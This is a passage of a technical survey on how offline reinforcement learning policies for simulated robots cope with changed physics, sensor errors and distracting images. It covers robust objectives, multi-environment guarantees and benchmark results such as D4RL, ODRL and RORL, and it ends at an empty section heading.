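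*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper with a similar choice. It can find the otters by peeking through windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a map. With practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map is the worse choice if the robot misreads more than 5% of unfamiliar maps.

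They also ran an experiment in which policies with the same training performance got different results on new cases. A program had to guess the label of a clothing photograph until it was right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. A standard online algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per photograph, so when its answer for a new photograph was wrong, it repeated that answer at every later step. Two variants did better on the new photographs. One switched to random guesses after a mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

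### Why the log cannot identify the changed environment

Anyone who knew $p$ could work out which route to take. But suppose the log was collected on dry ground, and at deployment the ground may either still be dry or have ice beside the drop, making $p$ 1%. The log is the same in both cases, so an offline learner, which computes its policy from the log, must produce the same policy for both.

The long route scores 4 points less than the short one on dry ground and about 4.6 points more on ice. A policy that takes the short route with probability $q$ therefore loses $4(1-q)$ points on dry ground and $4.6q$ on ice, compared with always taking the better route. Setting $q$ to about 0.47 minimizes the worst-case loss, which is then 2.1 points on either surface. Neither a larger log nor a better algorithm can reduce this loss. The nominal score can't help either, because the short route's nominal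 score is 90 whichever surface the policy is deployed on.

The possible environments can all be very close to the simulator and still have opposite best actions. In a proof about the limits of direct transfer, *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses a simulator in which each of two actions leads to each of two states with probability 1/2. In one real environment, the first action leads to the first state with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$, and the second action does so with probability $1/2 - \epsilon$. In the other, these probabilities are swapped, which also reverses which action is best.

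The same limit applies to statistical tests for danger. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers a tester who knows the deployment conditions but has data only from baseline conditions. If a safe and an unsafe system would produce the same baseline data, any test will flag both equally often, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the unsafe system at most 5% of the time.

Missing data can cause a similar ambiguity even if the environment doesn't change. If nobody in the log ever walked beside the drop, the log is consistent with both values of $p$ for the nominal environment itself. Ghosh and colleagues model this by treating the test environment as drawn at random from all the environments that fit the training evidence, and they note that their theory covers offline learning. The policy with the best expected return across these environments may choose actions that aren't optimal in any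 of them. D4RL tests how a method copes with this ambiguity, because running the policy in the nominal simulator shows what happens beside the drop, though it doesn't show whether there will be ice later.

Some changes to an environment leave the best policy the same. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) analyses one-step decisions in which the learner sees a context and picks an action. If only how often each context occurs changes, the best action in each context stays the same, although the log may contain few examples of contexts that have become common. If the rewards for the actions change, the best policy may be completely different. Start states in longer tasks resemble contexts in this respect, because an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is optimal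 from every start state.

When the physics changes, the learner needs an assumption that connects the two environments. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), for example, assumes that physics and rewards vary smoothly with a parameter, and uses a linear approximation to generate artificial data for nearby parameter values. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that stays close to optimal under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

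### The robust objective

One response is to give up on identifying the changed environment and prepare for a whole set of them. The robust objective is to find the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P).$$

$J(\pi,P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under transition function $P$, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the transition functions to prepare for. If the set for the two routes includes failure rates up to 0.4%, the short route has a return of at least 86.5 and is still better. If it includes rates up to 1%, the long route is better. The log is the same in both cases, so the choice of route depends on how large a set the researcher chose.

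*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) optimises this objective using only a log from the nominal environment. Its set contains every transition function within total variation $\rho$ of the nominal one at each state and action. The worst case shifts up to $\rho$ of the probability from the best next states to the worst, so the paper's algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), can estimate it from averages over the logged data. This does not contradict the argument about ice, because the researcher has to supply $\rho$.

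Choosing the set requires assumptions about its size and shape, and the guarantee holds only if the set contains the deployment environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes building the set from the log by including all transition probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies. The guarantee then holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true environment. But this set represents uncertainty about the environment that produced the log, so as the log grows, the set shrinks towards the nominal environment and may exclude the changes that matter in deployment. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), which combines a log with new data from a changed environment, also treats a known limit on the size of the shift as a necessary assumption.

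RFQI and many other algorithms need the set to be "rectangular". In the strictest version, the worst transition for each state and action is chosen independently of all the others, as if an opponent could put ice under any step. Real changes are usually more coordinated. For example, one friction coefficient applies to the whole floor. Suppose the long route takes 40 steps and the set allows a 1% failure rate everywhere. The long route's worst-case return then falls to about 58, below the short route's 81, so the robust choice is again the short route beside the drop.

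*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that rectangular sets can make policies overly conservative, but that even approximating the worst-case return is NP-hard for unrestricted sets, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The choice of distance can also exclude the changed environment from the set. In a deterministic simulator with continuous states, a total-variation set with $\rho$ below 1 doesn't contain the heavier robot, because that robot doesn't reach exactly the nominal next state. RFQI may still do well on such a robot, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover it.

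A policy with memory can sometimes avoid most of the loss in return that caution causes. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible environments and two actions, where the action that leads to a reward in one environment leads to nothing in the other. The policy faces this choice every second step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy without memory picks at random and has a worst-case return of about 24.9. A policy that remembers the result of its first attempt can choose correctly from then on, which raises the worst-case return to about 49.3.

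### Learning from several environments

Data from several environments can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. If deployment might be dry or icy, the short route has the higher average return as long as fewer than about 46% of environments are icy. That percentage can be estimated from logs of many environments, but not from a log of just one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove how well a policy learned offline can perform in new environments. The training data are $K$ trajectories from each of $n$ environments drawn independently from a distribution. The learner must find one policy with a high average return over that distribution, without data from the environments where the policy will be used. Because the target is an average, a policy can meet it and still do badly in a rare environment.

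Wang and colleagues' first result is negative. If the log doesn't record which environment each trajectory came from, the pooled data looks exactly like data from a single "average" environment, and the best policy for that environment may be a bad one. In their example, the logs come from near-optimal policies for two environments, and each log shows a different action earning 1. Both actions look perfect in the pooled log, but a policy that chooses between them averages 0 across the two environments. A third action, which looks worthless in the log, averages 0.5. They suggest that this problem helps explain why behaviour cloning sometimes generalises better than offline reinforcement learning. The example doesn't support that, since a clone of the pooled log would mostly copy the same two actions.

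With labelled environments, they prove positive results for two algorithms. Pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM) makes a cautious estimate of each candidate policy's return in each environment, then picks the policy with the best average. Pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO) goes through the environments one at a time, adjusting its policy after each, and returns one of the resulting policies at random. For PPPO, with probability at least 2/3, the shortfall from the best possible average return is at most

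$$10\left(\sqrt{\frac{H^2\log|\mathcal{A}|}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{i,\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)\big]\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\Gamma_{i,h}$ measures how uncertain the log from environment $i$ leaves the estimates at step $h$. The expectation follows the best policy $\pi^*$ in that environment. The second term shrinks as each log covers that policy's behaviour better. The first depends on the number of environments, and no amount of extra data from the same ones reduces it.

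With one environment and at least two actions, the first term alone exceeds $H$, the largest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is the case for D4RL's locomotion datasets, which use a single setting of the physics for each robot. Even with only two actions, keeping the first term to 5% of the largest possible return takes about 28,000 environments. That number is sufficient, but a learner may well need far fewer. The theorems also assume that the deployment environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments, so they wouldn't cover a robot trained on logs from thousands of dry floors and then deployed on ice.

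Liao and colleagues show that as few as two sources can be enough if the researcher knows what each has in common with the target. For example, a treatment may work by lowering blood pressure. At one hospital, it may change patients' blood pressure as it would in the target patients. At another, patients with a given blood pressure may recover at the same rate as target patients with that blood pressure. The researcher can then predict the treatment's effect on the target patients by combining the first hospital's blood pressures with the second's recovery rates, even though neither hospital's patients match the target patients in both respects.

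## Experiments that change the physics

Theory puts only a loose limit on how much return a policy loses when the physics changes. Researchers have measured the loss by altering a simulated robot and running trained policies on it. Results range from small gains to losses of about 90%, depending on the robot, which setting changed, and by how much.

### Building a perturbed variant

A perturbed variant is a benchmark environment with one or more settings changed for testing. Making one for D4RL's robots takes little more than editing a text file, because MuJoCo reads each robot from a model file that lists its body parts, joints and motors, along with constants such as gravity. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) document their edits to these files in *ODRL*, a benchmark for learning under changed physics. To halve gravity for HalfCheetah, they write `gravity="0 0 -4.905"` in place of the usual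 −9.81 metres per second squared. To change friction, they multiply the friction coefficients. To imitate a damaged joint, they narrow its range of motion. Hopper's foot normally swings 45 degrees either way, but only 9 degrees in the hardest version. They also shrink or enlarge legs, feet and torsos.

The policy still receives the same list of positions and velocities and outputs the same list of torques, so the trained network runs without modification. The reward formula also stays the same, so Hopper still earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. The researcher loads the trained policy with its weights frozen and averages its return over test episodes, as in a nominal test. The difference between this average and the nominal one measures the effect of the edit on that policy.

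An edit can change more than its name suggests. If the model file doesn't state a part's mass, MuJoCo calculates it from the part's size and density, so a shorter leg is usually lighter. But the Adroit hand's file states the mass of each finger segment, so the shrunken fingers in ODRL weigh as much as the originals. Shortening Hopper also makes its termination rule stricter, because an episode ends when the torso drops below a fixed height.

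Researchers also have to choose a scale for scoring policies. Suppose a policy earns a return of 1,600 on a heavier Hopper. Its score is about 50 with D4RL's usual reference returns. But the heavier robot may be harder for any policy to control. If an expert trained on it earned 2,000 and random actions earned about 0, the policy would score 80 on a scale set by those returns. Researchers can use D4RL's scale to measure how much return the policy lost because of the change, or the heavier robot's scale to measure how close the policy comes to a good one for that robot. Lyu and colleagues use separate reference returns for each changed environment.

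Perturbed variants can be used for two kinds of test. In a zero-shot test, the learner gets no data from the changed environment and no further training. In an adaptation test, it gets some data from that environment before being scored.

### Scaling mass and damping together

In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (2021), Ball, Lu and colleagues ran one of the earliest zero-shot tests on D4RL data. They started with MOPO, an existing method that learns several models of the physics from the log, trains a policy inside them, and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the models are uncertain.

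After training, Ball and colleagues scaled the robot's mass and its joint damping (how strongly the joints resist movement). They tested seven values of each on HalfCheetah, from 0.25 to 1.75 times nominal (49 combinations), and five values of each on Walker2d, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal (25 combinations). Including tests on other robots and body shapes, they covered more than 100 changed settings.

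A MOPO policy trained on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data matched the published result at the nominal setting and did slightly better with 0.75 times the mass and normal damping. But at one extreme of the grid of mass and damping settings, its return was often below 1,000, which means the robot was failing to run. Ball and colleagues put the worst-case loss for existing methods at 90%, but MOPO is the only existing method in their grid comparison.

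Their own method, Augmented World Models (AugWM), adds artificial variety to training. When a learned model predicts that an action will change the state from $s$ to $s'$, the method replaces $s'$ with

$$s + z \odot (s' - s),$$

where $z$ is a list of random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, one for each component of the state, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The policy receives $z$ as an extra input. At test time nobody knows the right factors, so the program estimates them from the current episode by fitting a linear model. It starts using the estimates after 300 steps.

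The table gives average returns over each grid, including the nominal setting.

| Training data | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, AugWM | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, AugWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,303 | 2,818 | 569 | 706 |
| Medium-replay | 3,447 | 3,948 | 946 | 1,317 |
| Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium-expert | 1,590 | 2,885 | 1,062 | 2,521 |

AugWM's advantage was statistically significant in five of the eight comparisons. For HalfCheetah, the advantage was about 10 points on D4RL's scale with medium-expert data and a tenth of a point with medium data.

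The comparison isn't quite even, because the MOPO policy is frozen while the AugWM policy adjusts to what happens during the episode. But on the medium-replay HalfCheetah data, this adjustment added only about 80 to the average return, out of a total gain of about 500. Most of the gain came from the variety in training, which would also help a policy that couldn't adjust.

Better demonstrations did not reliably produce more robust policies. On HalfCheetah, MOPO averaged 1,590 after training on medium-expert data, about half of what it averaged after training on medium data. The result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 766. The averages also don't show how much of the difference already existed at the nominal setting.

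Smaller changes reduced MOPO's return less. When Ball and colleagues scaled the mass and width of one HalfCheetah body part, MOPO's return averaged 4,891 with a factor of 1.25 and 5,151 with a factor of 0.75, both well above any of its averages over the grid. For the four-legged Ant, they had to generate their own training data. MOPO averaged 1,370 with one crippled leg and 700 with two. AugWM raised these averages to 1,680 and 795, a much smaller gain with two crippled legs than with one.

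Another AugWM experiment changed the physics mid-episode, cutting HalfCheetah's mass to 75% and its damping to 50% of nominal after 500 of 1,500 steps. The MOPO policy kept applying the same force, and the lighter robot fell forward. AugWM's reward also dropped at first, but rose above its earlier level once it had updated its estimates.

### Sweeping one parameter at a time

A grid average can hide where a policy starts to fail. Panaganti and colleagues instead varied the physical parameters one at a time and plotted a policy's return at each value. They compared RFQI, their algorithm for the robust objective, with ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which learns from the same data without accounting for a worst case. Each plotted return is an average over 20 episodes. The table gives approximate returns at the parameter values they highlight.

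| Robot and training data | Change at test | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, D4RL medium | joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Hopper, custom dataset | foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

With a 30% change in Hopper's damping, RFQI kept nearly all of its nominal return. On D4RL's scale, it scored about 93, against 44 for FQI. RFQI's return on Hopper typically stays almost flat near the nominal value and then declines gradually, while FQI's falls sooner and further. On HalfCheetah, RFQI's return stayed at around 5,500 even when the stiffness changed by more than half.

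On the same D4RL data, RFQI and FQI performed similarly when Panaganti and colleagues changed the range of Hopper's motors or the stiffness of its thigh joint, and when they changed HalfCheetah's joint damping or joint friction. So under a change in damping, RFQI more than doubled FQI's return for Hopper but made little difference for HalfCheetah. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that changing some parameters makes the problem very hard when the data isn't representative with respect to them. A method's success with one parameter or robot is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

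The custom Hopper dataset may have helped both algorithms. The policy that collected it had learned with the motors limited to 85% of their usual range, and it took random actions 30% of the time during collection. The resulting data is much more varied than D4RL's medium data. Since FQI learned from the same dataset, the gap between the algorithms reflects the difference in method, but the high return of 3,200 may depend partly on the data.

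RFQI also needs a value for $\rho$, the size of the change to prepare for. Panaganti and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.6 and found 0.5 best for Hopper and 0.3 best for HalfCheetah. Someone with only a log would have to choose $\rho$ without seeing any returns from the changed robot.

### DARA and the use of data from a changed robot

A company that replaces its robots may have a large log from the old model and a few recordings from the new one. DARA (dynamics-aware reward augmentation; Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) is an early offline method for this situation. It trains on both datasets but lowers the reward for steps that would be unlikely under the new robot's physics.

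Papers on this problem use "source" for the environment with plenty of data and "target" for the one in which the policy has to work. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, DARA trains classifiers to tell the two apart. One estimates the probability $q$ that a step came from the source or the target, given the state, the action and the next state. The other sees only the state and the action. Together they give an estimate of how the physics differs:

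$$\frac{T_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a)}{T_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a)} \approx \frac{q(\text{target}|s,a,s')}{q(\text{source}|s,a,s')} \times \frac{q(\text{source}|s,a)}{q(\text{target}|s,a)}.$$

The second fraction on the right corrects for how often each dataset contains that state and action, which leaves only the difference in what happens next. In Lyu and colleagues' implementation, the penalty is 0.1 times the logarithm of the inverse ratio. If a next state is ten times as likely in the source as in the target, the reward for that step falls by $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23.

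DARA's classifiers need examples from both environments, so DARA can correct an old log for a change that has already happened, but it can't prepare a policy for an unknown change.

### ODRL

Lyu and colleagues built ODRL as a standard benchmark for this kind of problem, partly because earlier papers had each tested on environments of their own. Its unmodified robots and mazes serve as the source, and the perturbed variants as the target.

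| Environment | What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Four locomotion robots | friction | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times nominal |
| Four locomotion robots | strength of gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times nominal |
| Four locomotion robots | range of a joint, such as Ant's hips or ankles | mostly 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 times nominal |
| Four locomotion robots | size of a body part | from 0.2 to 2.5 times nominal, depending on the part |
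| Adroit hand | joint range of the index finger and thumb, or length of the segments in every finger except the thumb | 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of nominal |
| AntMaze | position of the walls | six layouts for each of three maze sizes |

The four robots, Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, have 20 variants each, which makes 80 locomotion tasks. The hand has another 24 tasks and the mazes have 18. The mazes keep their original start and goal positions. Some of the changes are extreme, such as five times normal gravity, where a robot has to hold up five times its usual weight with the same motors.

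The source and the target can each be a fixed dataset or a simulator that the learner may use during training. Fixed source datasets for the locomotion tasks come from D4RL. A fixed target dataset has only 5,000 steps for the locomotion robots and the hand, and 10,000 for the mazes. For locomotion, 5,000 steps equals five full-length episodes, or 0.5% of a typical D4RL dataset. A learner that can use the target simulator gets 100,000 steps in it. Lyu and colleagues keep these budgets small because existing offline methods can learn good policies from a large target dataset alone, which would make the source data unnecessary.

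ODRL scores policies only in the target environment, not in the source. It tests adaptation, because the learner has samples that show how the physics has changed and can adjust the policy before it is scored. This is a good model of the company with new robots and a few recordings. It doesn't cover a motor that weakens overnight, because the policy has to cope before anyone has collected new data. A policy that has learned to walk under doubled gravity from 5,000 recorded steps may still fall as soon as the gravity changes again. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much return the original policy would have lost without the new data.

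No method did best across all of ODRL's tasks. With both datasets fixed, Lyu and colleagues compared DARA and a similar method, BOSA, with two ordinary offline methods trained on the two datasets mixed together. The ordinary methods did better on some of the four Ant and Walker2d variants tested. Expert data from the source or the target did not guarantee a better policy. The mazes were much harder than most of the locomotion tasks, and no method earned a meaningful return in a changed maze, even with access to both simulators.

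Larger changes were not always harder to adapt to. Almost all the methods did well on an Ant whose ankles could move through only a fifth of their normal range, given a simulator for the source and a small dataset for the target. A learner with data from the damaged robot may be able to find a gait that hardly uses the ankles. The scoring scale may also contribute. ODRL compares each policy with an expert on the same damaged robot, so if the damage lowers the expert's return too, the score may barely change.

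Lyu and colleagues also compared performance in the source and the target, and concluded that source performance doesn't reliably predict target performance. One method, VGDF, did well on an Ant with half the normal friction but poorly on the original. Two others, including an online relative of DARA, learned fairly good policies for the source but typically struggled in the target. Most of the remaining methods did well in both. This is limited evidence against D4RL scores, because it comes from two tasks and all the policies had trained with target data, which VGDF uses to select suitable source data. The comparison doesn't show how well a nominal score predicts a policy's performance on a changed robot when the policy has never had data from that robot.

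### Changing the robot again after training

In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on data from two environments and tested them zero-shot in a third. Their example is a manipulation robot whose policy learns from an imperfect simulator and from recordings of the robot itself. The robot's parts then wear out, so its physics no longer matches even the recordings.

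In their first experiment, they used D4RL's Hopper as the target and trained a policy on the full hopper-expert dataset and a million steps from a Hopper with restricted joints. The training method, IGDF, selects useful source data. They then tested the policy on the original Hopper and on versions with ODRL's three levels of joint restriction. It lost 40.9% of its performance at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level, even though its training data included a Hopper with restricted joints.

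When Qiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 10% of the D4RL data, the percentage loss was greater at every level. They suggest that a small dataset represents the physics less accurately and that the policy overfits to it. If so, a method that looks adequate on a small dataset in the unperturbed environment may have weaknesses that only a perturbed test would reveal.

Their own algorithm, DROCO, adds caution when it learns from source data. It trains several models on the target data and uses them to predict where each source step would have led in the target. The lowest of the predicted values helps set the penalty for that step. Qiao and colleagues compared DROCO with IGDF and OTDF, another method that filters source data, using HalfCheetah expert data from the original robot and from one with restricted joints. The table shows the results under the mildest level of resized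 body parts, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Method | Score on the original robot | Loss on the resized robot | Score on the resized robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTDF | 79.6 | 62.4% | 29.9 |
| DROCO | 67.4 | 42.1% | 39.0 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 78.9% | 10.0 |

OTDF scored about 12 points higher than DROCO on the original robot but about 9 points lower on the resized one. Someone who expected the robot's shape to change would pick the worse method if they relied on a benchmark that tested only the original robot. Qiao and colleagues attribute DROCO's weaker results in unperturbed tests on some datasets to a trade-off between performance and robustness.

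For DROCO, the kind of change mattered as much as the choice of method. With mildly restricted joints, its score fell by 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while the other two methods each lost more than half of theirs. Qiao and colleagues think DROCO lost less of its score with restricted joints than with resized parts because its training data included restricted joints but not resized parts. They also ran an adversarial test that moves the robot at each step to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. At the largest scale they used, DROCO lost 37.9% of its score, OTDF 73.6% and IGDF 84.0%.

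These losses are large compared with what Ball and colleagues found when they resized HalfCheetah's body parts by 25%. MOPO still averaged about 5,000 in those tests, roughly 42 points on D4RL's scale, whereas OTDF fell from 79.6 to about 30. Policies trained on expert data may depend more on the robot's exact shape, since that data contains only fast, precise running. But the experiments used different algorithms and different changes to the robot, so the cause is uncertain. DROCO's advantage in these comparisons was also measured with only one pair of training datasets.

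### Inside and outside the training range

Another approach is to train on logs from many versions of a robot, so that the policy learns how its behaviour should depend on the physics. In offline meta-reinforcement learning, the learner gets a separate dataset for each version. At test time it receives a small sample of data, called the context, from a new version. A trained network converts the context into a short vector that identifies the new version to the policy.

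The new version may fall inside or outside the range of the training data. If the training robots weigh between 0.8 and 1.2 times the nominal mass, for example, a robot at 1.1 requires interpolation and one at 1.5 requires extrapolation. Wang and colleagues' guarantees for learning from several environments don't cover such deliberate extrapolation.

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, report the two cases separately. They varied mass and friction for Hopper and Walker and held back part of each parameter's range. Their method, PLATO, creates codes further from the centre of the training codes and uses learned models to predict short runs with those codes. It gives less weight to steps where the models' predictions disagree. The table compares PLATO with the average of all six methods they tested,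 including PLATO. These returns aren't on D4RL's scale from 0 to 100.

| Robot and parameter | Six-method average, inside range | Six-method average, outside range | PLATO, inside range | PLATO, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 531 | 452 | 584 | 508 |
| Hopper, friction | 525 | 354 | 526 | 369 |
| Walker, mass | 346 | 338 | 507 | 401 |
| Walker, friction | 471 | 425 | 682 | 649 |

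On average, returns fell by about a third for Hopper and a tenth for Walker when friction was outside the training range. When mass was outside its range, they fell by 15% for Hopper and only 2% for Walker. Three of the six methods had slightly or moderately higher returns outside Walker's mass range than inside it, so a robot outside the training range isn't necessarily harder to control.

PLATO had the highest average return outside the range in all four cases. Its lead was large for Walker's friction, where the next-best method earned 454, but negligible for Hopper's friction, where the next-best earned 366. CSRO, an earlier method whose encoder PLATO reuses, had a clear lead inside the range for Hopper's friction, with a return of 584. Its return fell to 358 outside the range, behind PLATO and one other method. The standard deviations outside the range were between 29 and 48 for these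 three methods, so their order there is uncertain.

This is an adaptation test even though the policy's weights stay fixed, because the policy receives data from the new robot. The data may also help detect an unfamiliar robot. When Hopper's friction varied, PLATO's learned models disagreed about 13 times as much on robots outside the training range as on those inside it. A program could use this disagreement to warn an operator that the friction was unfamiliar, but only after collecting some data under the new conditions.

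## Experiments that change observations and actions

A policy can fail even when the robot's body and the floor are unchanged since the data was collected. A joint sensor may give a wrong reading, or a motor may deliver less torque than the policy requested. Researchers test for such failures by altering the observations and actions that pass between the simulator and the policy.

### Where the change enters

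An observation test gives the policy an altered version $\hat{s}_t$ of the state $s_t$. The robot is still in $s_t$ and the physics is unchanged, but the policy chooses an action for $\hat{s}_t$. An action test gives the policy the true state, then sends the simulator an altered version $\tilde{a}_t$ of the action $a_t$ that the policy chose.

For the policy, altering its actions is equivalent to altering the physics. If every motor delivers 70% of the requested torque, the transition function becomes $T'(s'|s,a) = T(s'|s,0.7a)$. Distorting the observations in a fixed way is instead equivalent to running a different policy in the unmodified simulator.

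Most of these tests limit the size of the change with a number $\epsilon$. For observations, each reading may be wrong by at most $\epsilon$. For actions, the limit usually applies to the proportional error, so $\epsilon = 0.3$ means each motor delivers between 70% and 130% of the requested torque.

Within a limit on the size of each error, a researcher can draw the errors at random or search for the ones that do the most harm. Random errors can do much less harm because they partly cancel. HalfCheetah's policy receives 17 readings. Suppose it adds them to get a motor command, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. If every reading is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the command is off by 1.7. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the command is typically off by about 0.24, roughly a seventh as much.

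### Errors in sensor readings

In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of error on policies trained on D4RL's medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They rescaled each reading to have a standard deviation of 1 and altered the observations at every step. They set limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations on how much each reading could change. They ran 10 episodes for each policy and averaged the results over four training seeds.

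The experiments used two kinds of worst-case search, or "attack". The action-difference attack searches for the observation that most changes the policy's action. The lowest-value attack searches for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value in the robot's true state. Each attack either took the best of 50 random candidates or improved 20 candidates with ten gradient steps.

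The three methods Yang and colleagues compared all train ten value networks and use the lowest estimate. SAC-10 makes only this change to soft actor-critic. EDAC also trains the networks to differ from one another. RORL, their own method, trains the policy and the value networks to respond similarly to similar observations. For Hopper and Walker2d, it also lowers the estimated values of actions in slightly altered states when the networks disagree.

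The table gives normalised scores. The last three columns are averages over the range of limits, and both attacks are the gradient versions.

| Robot | Method | No errors | Random errors | Action-difference attack | Lowest-value attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RORL | 66.8 | 58.6 | 38.0 | 28.2 |
| HalfCheetah | EDAC | 64.1 | 59.2 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-10 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 34.2 | 25.7 |
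| Walker2d | RORL | 102.4 | 94.1 | 56.9 | 43.3 |
| Walker2d | EDAC | 87.6 | 95.1 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| Walker2d | SAC-10 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | RORL | 104.8 | 84.8 | 53.9 | 34.7 |
| Hopper | EDAC | 103.6 | 72.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 |
| Hopper | SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Under the lowest-value attack, RORL lost about 39 points on HalfCheetah, 59 on Walker2d and 70 on Hopper. EDAC lost 39 on HalfCheetah, 52 on Walker2d and 80 on Hopper. SAC-10 lost 39 on HalfCheetah and 28 on Walker2d, but it had not learned to hop even without the attack. The losses are approximate, especially for RORL, because Yang and colleagues trained its policies with stronger smoothing for the attack tests than for the nominal ones, so its two sets of scores come from different policies.

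RORL had the highest score under both attacks on every robot. Its advantage was small on HalfCheetah, where it scored slightly worse than the other two methods under random errors. Yang and colleagues describe random errors as ineffective against methods with many value networks. The results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d fit that description, but on Hopper, EDAC's average under random errors was about 31 points below its nominal score.

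The score under attack also depends on how the attack searches for damaging errors. On Walker2d, RORL scored 91.0 when the action-difference attack picked from random candidates and 56.9 when it used gradients, with the same limits on the errors. A better search might lower the score further, so these results don't guarantee a minimum. The lowest-value attack may also be stronger against RORL than against EDAC, because it uses the value networks of the method under attack, and RORL's smoother networks guide the search better. When Yang and colleagues used the same networks to attack both methods on Walker2d, RORL's lead at the largest error limit grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points.

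Pessimism about altered states was the most important part of RORL on Walker2d. Removing it lowered the average score across all five tests from 71.2 to 45.2, while removing policy smoothing lowered it to 65.3 and removing value-network smoothing lowered it to 68.7. Adding only smoothing to EDAC worsened its overall performance under attack.

### Distracting images

A policy that works from camera images receives a lot of irrelevant information, such as the colour of the background. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) introduced V-D4RL, an image-based counterpart of D4RL, in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*. It uses three simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite: a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a humanoid. As in D4RL, the data comes from random, half-trained and expert policies. Most datasets have only 100,000 steps because images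 take up a lot of memory. Returns run from 0 to 1,000, and the score is the return divided by 10.

The distraction tests changed features such as the background and the robot's colour at three levels of severity. These changes don't affect the physics, so the images could be redrawn without changing the robot's movements. Policies were trained on different mixtures of ordinary and distracted images, then tested with no distraction, with a distraction from the training data, and with a new one of the same severity.

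The experiments tested two methods. DrQ+BC learns a policy and a value function from images and adds an imitation term. Offline DV2 learns a model that compresses each image into a short code and predicts future codes, then trains its policy inside that model. The table shows results for the mildest distractions.

| Method and task | Share of training images with distractions | No distraction | Distraction from training data | New distraction |
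|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC, cheetah | 0% | 79.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| DrQ+BC, cheetah | 50% | 72.3 | 82.2 | 8.5 |
| DrQ+BC, cheetah | 100% | 4.2 | 86.6 | 4.5 |
| Offline DV2, walker | 0% | 28.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Offline DV2, walker | 50% | 22.5 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Offline DV2, walker | 100% | 29.4 | 29.7 | 18.6 |

In the first row, the training data had no distractions, so both distractions were new to the policy. DrQ+BC lost nearly all of its score, although the cheetah, the floor and the task were the same. Training on a mixture solved the problem only for the distraction in the mixture. A policy trained entirely on images with a distraction did just as badly when tested without it.

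On new mild distractions, Offline DV2 kept 65% to 70% of its undistracted score when its training images were all ordinary or all distracted. With the most severe distractions and only ordinary training images, its score fell from 28.7 to 10.7. When Lu and colleagues converted the model's codes back into pictures, many of the pictures showed the walker in the correct pose against a background from the training data. The codes had apparently kept the information the policy needed. After the model was trained on two distractions, its reconstruction of one episode switched between the two backgrounds and often lost the pose.

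The comparison doesn't establish that learning a model makes a policy robust. Lu and colleagues tested each method on data where it had done well, so Offline DV2 learned from random walker data and DrQ+BC from a million steps of medium and expert cheetah data. When a policy scores only 28.7, its score also has much less room to fall.

### Visible changes to the body

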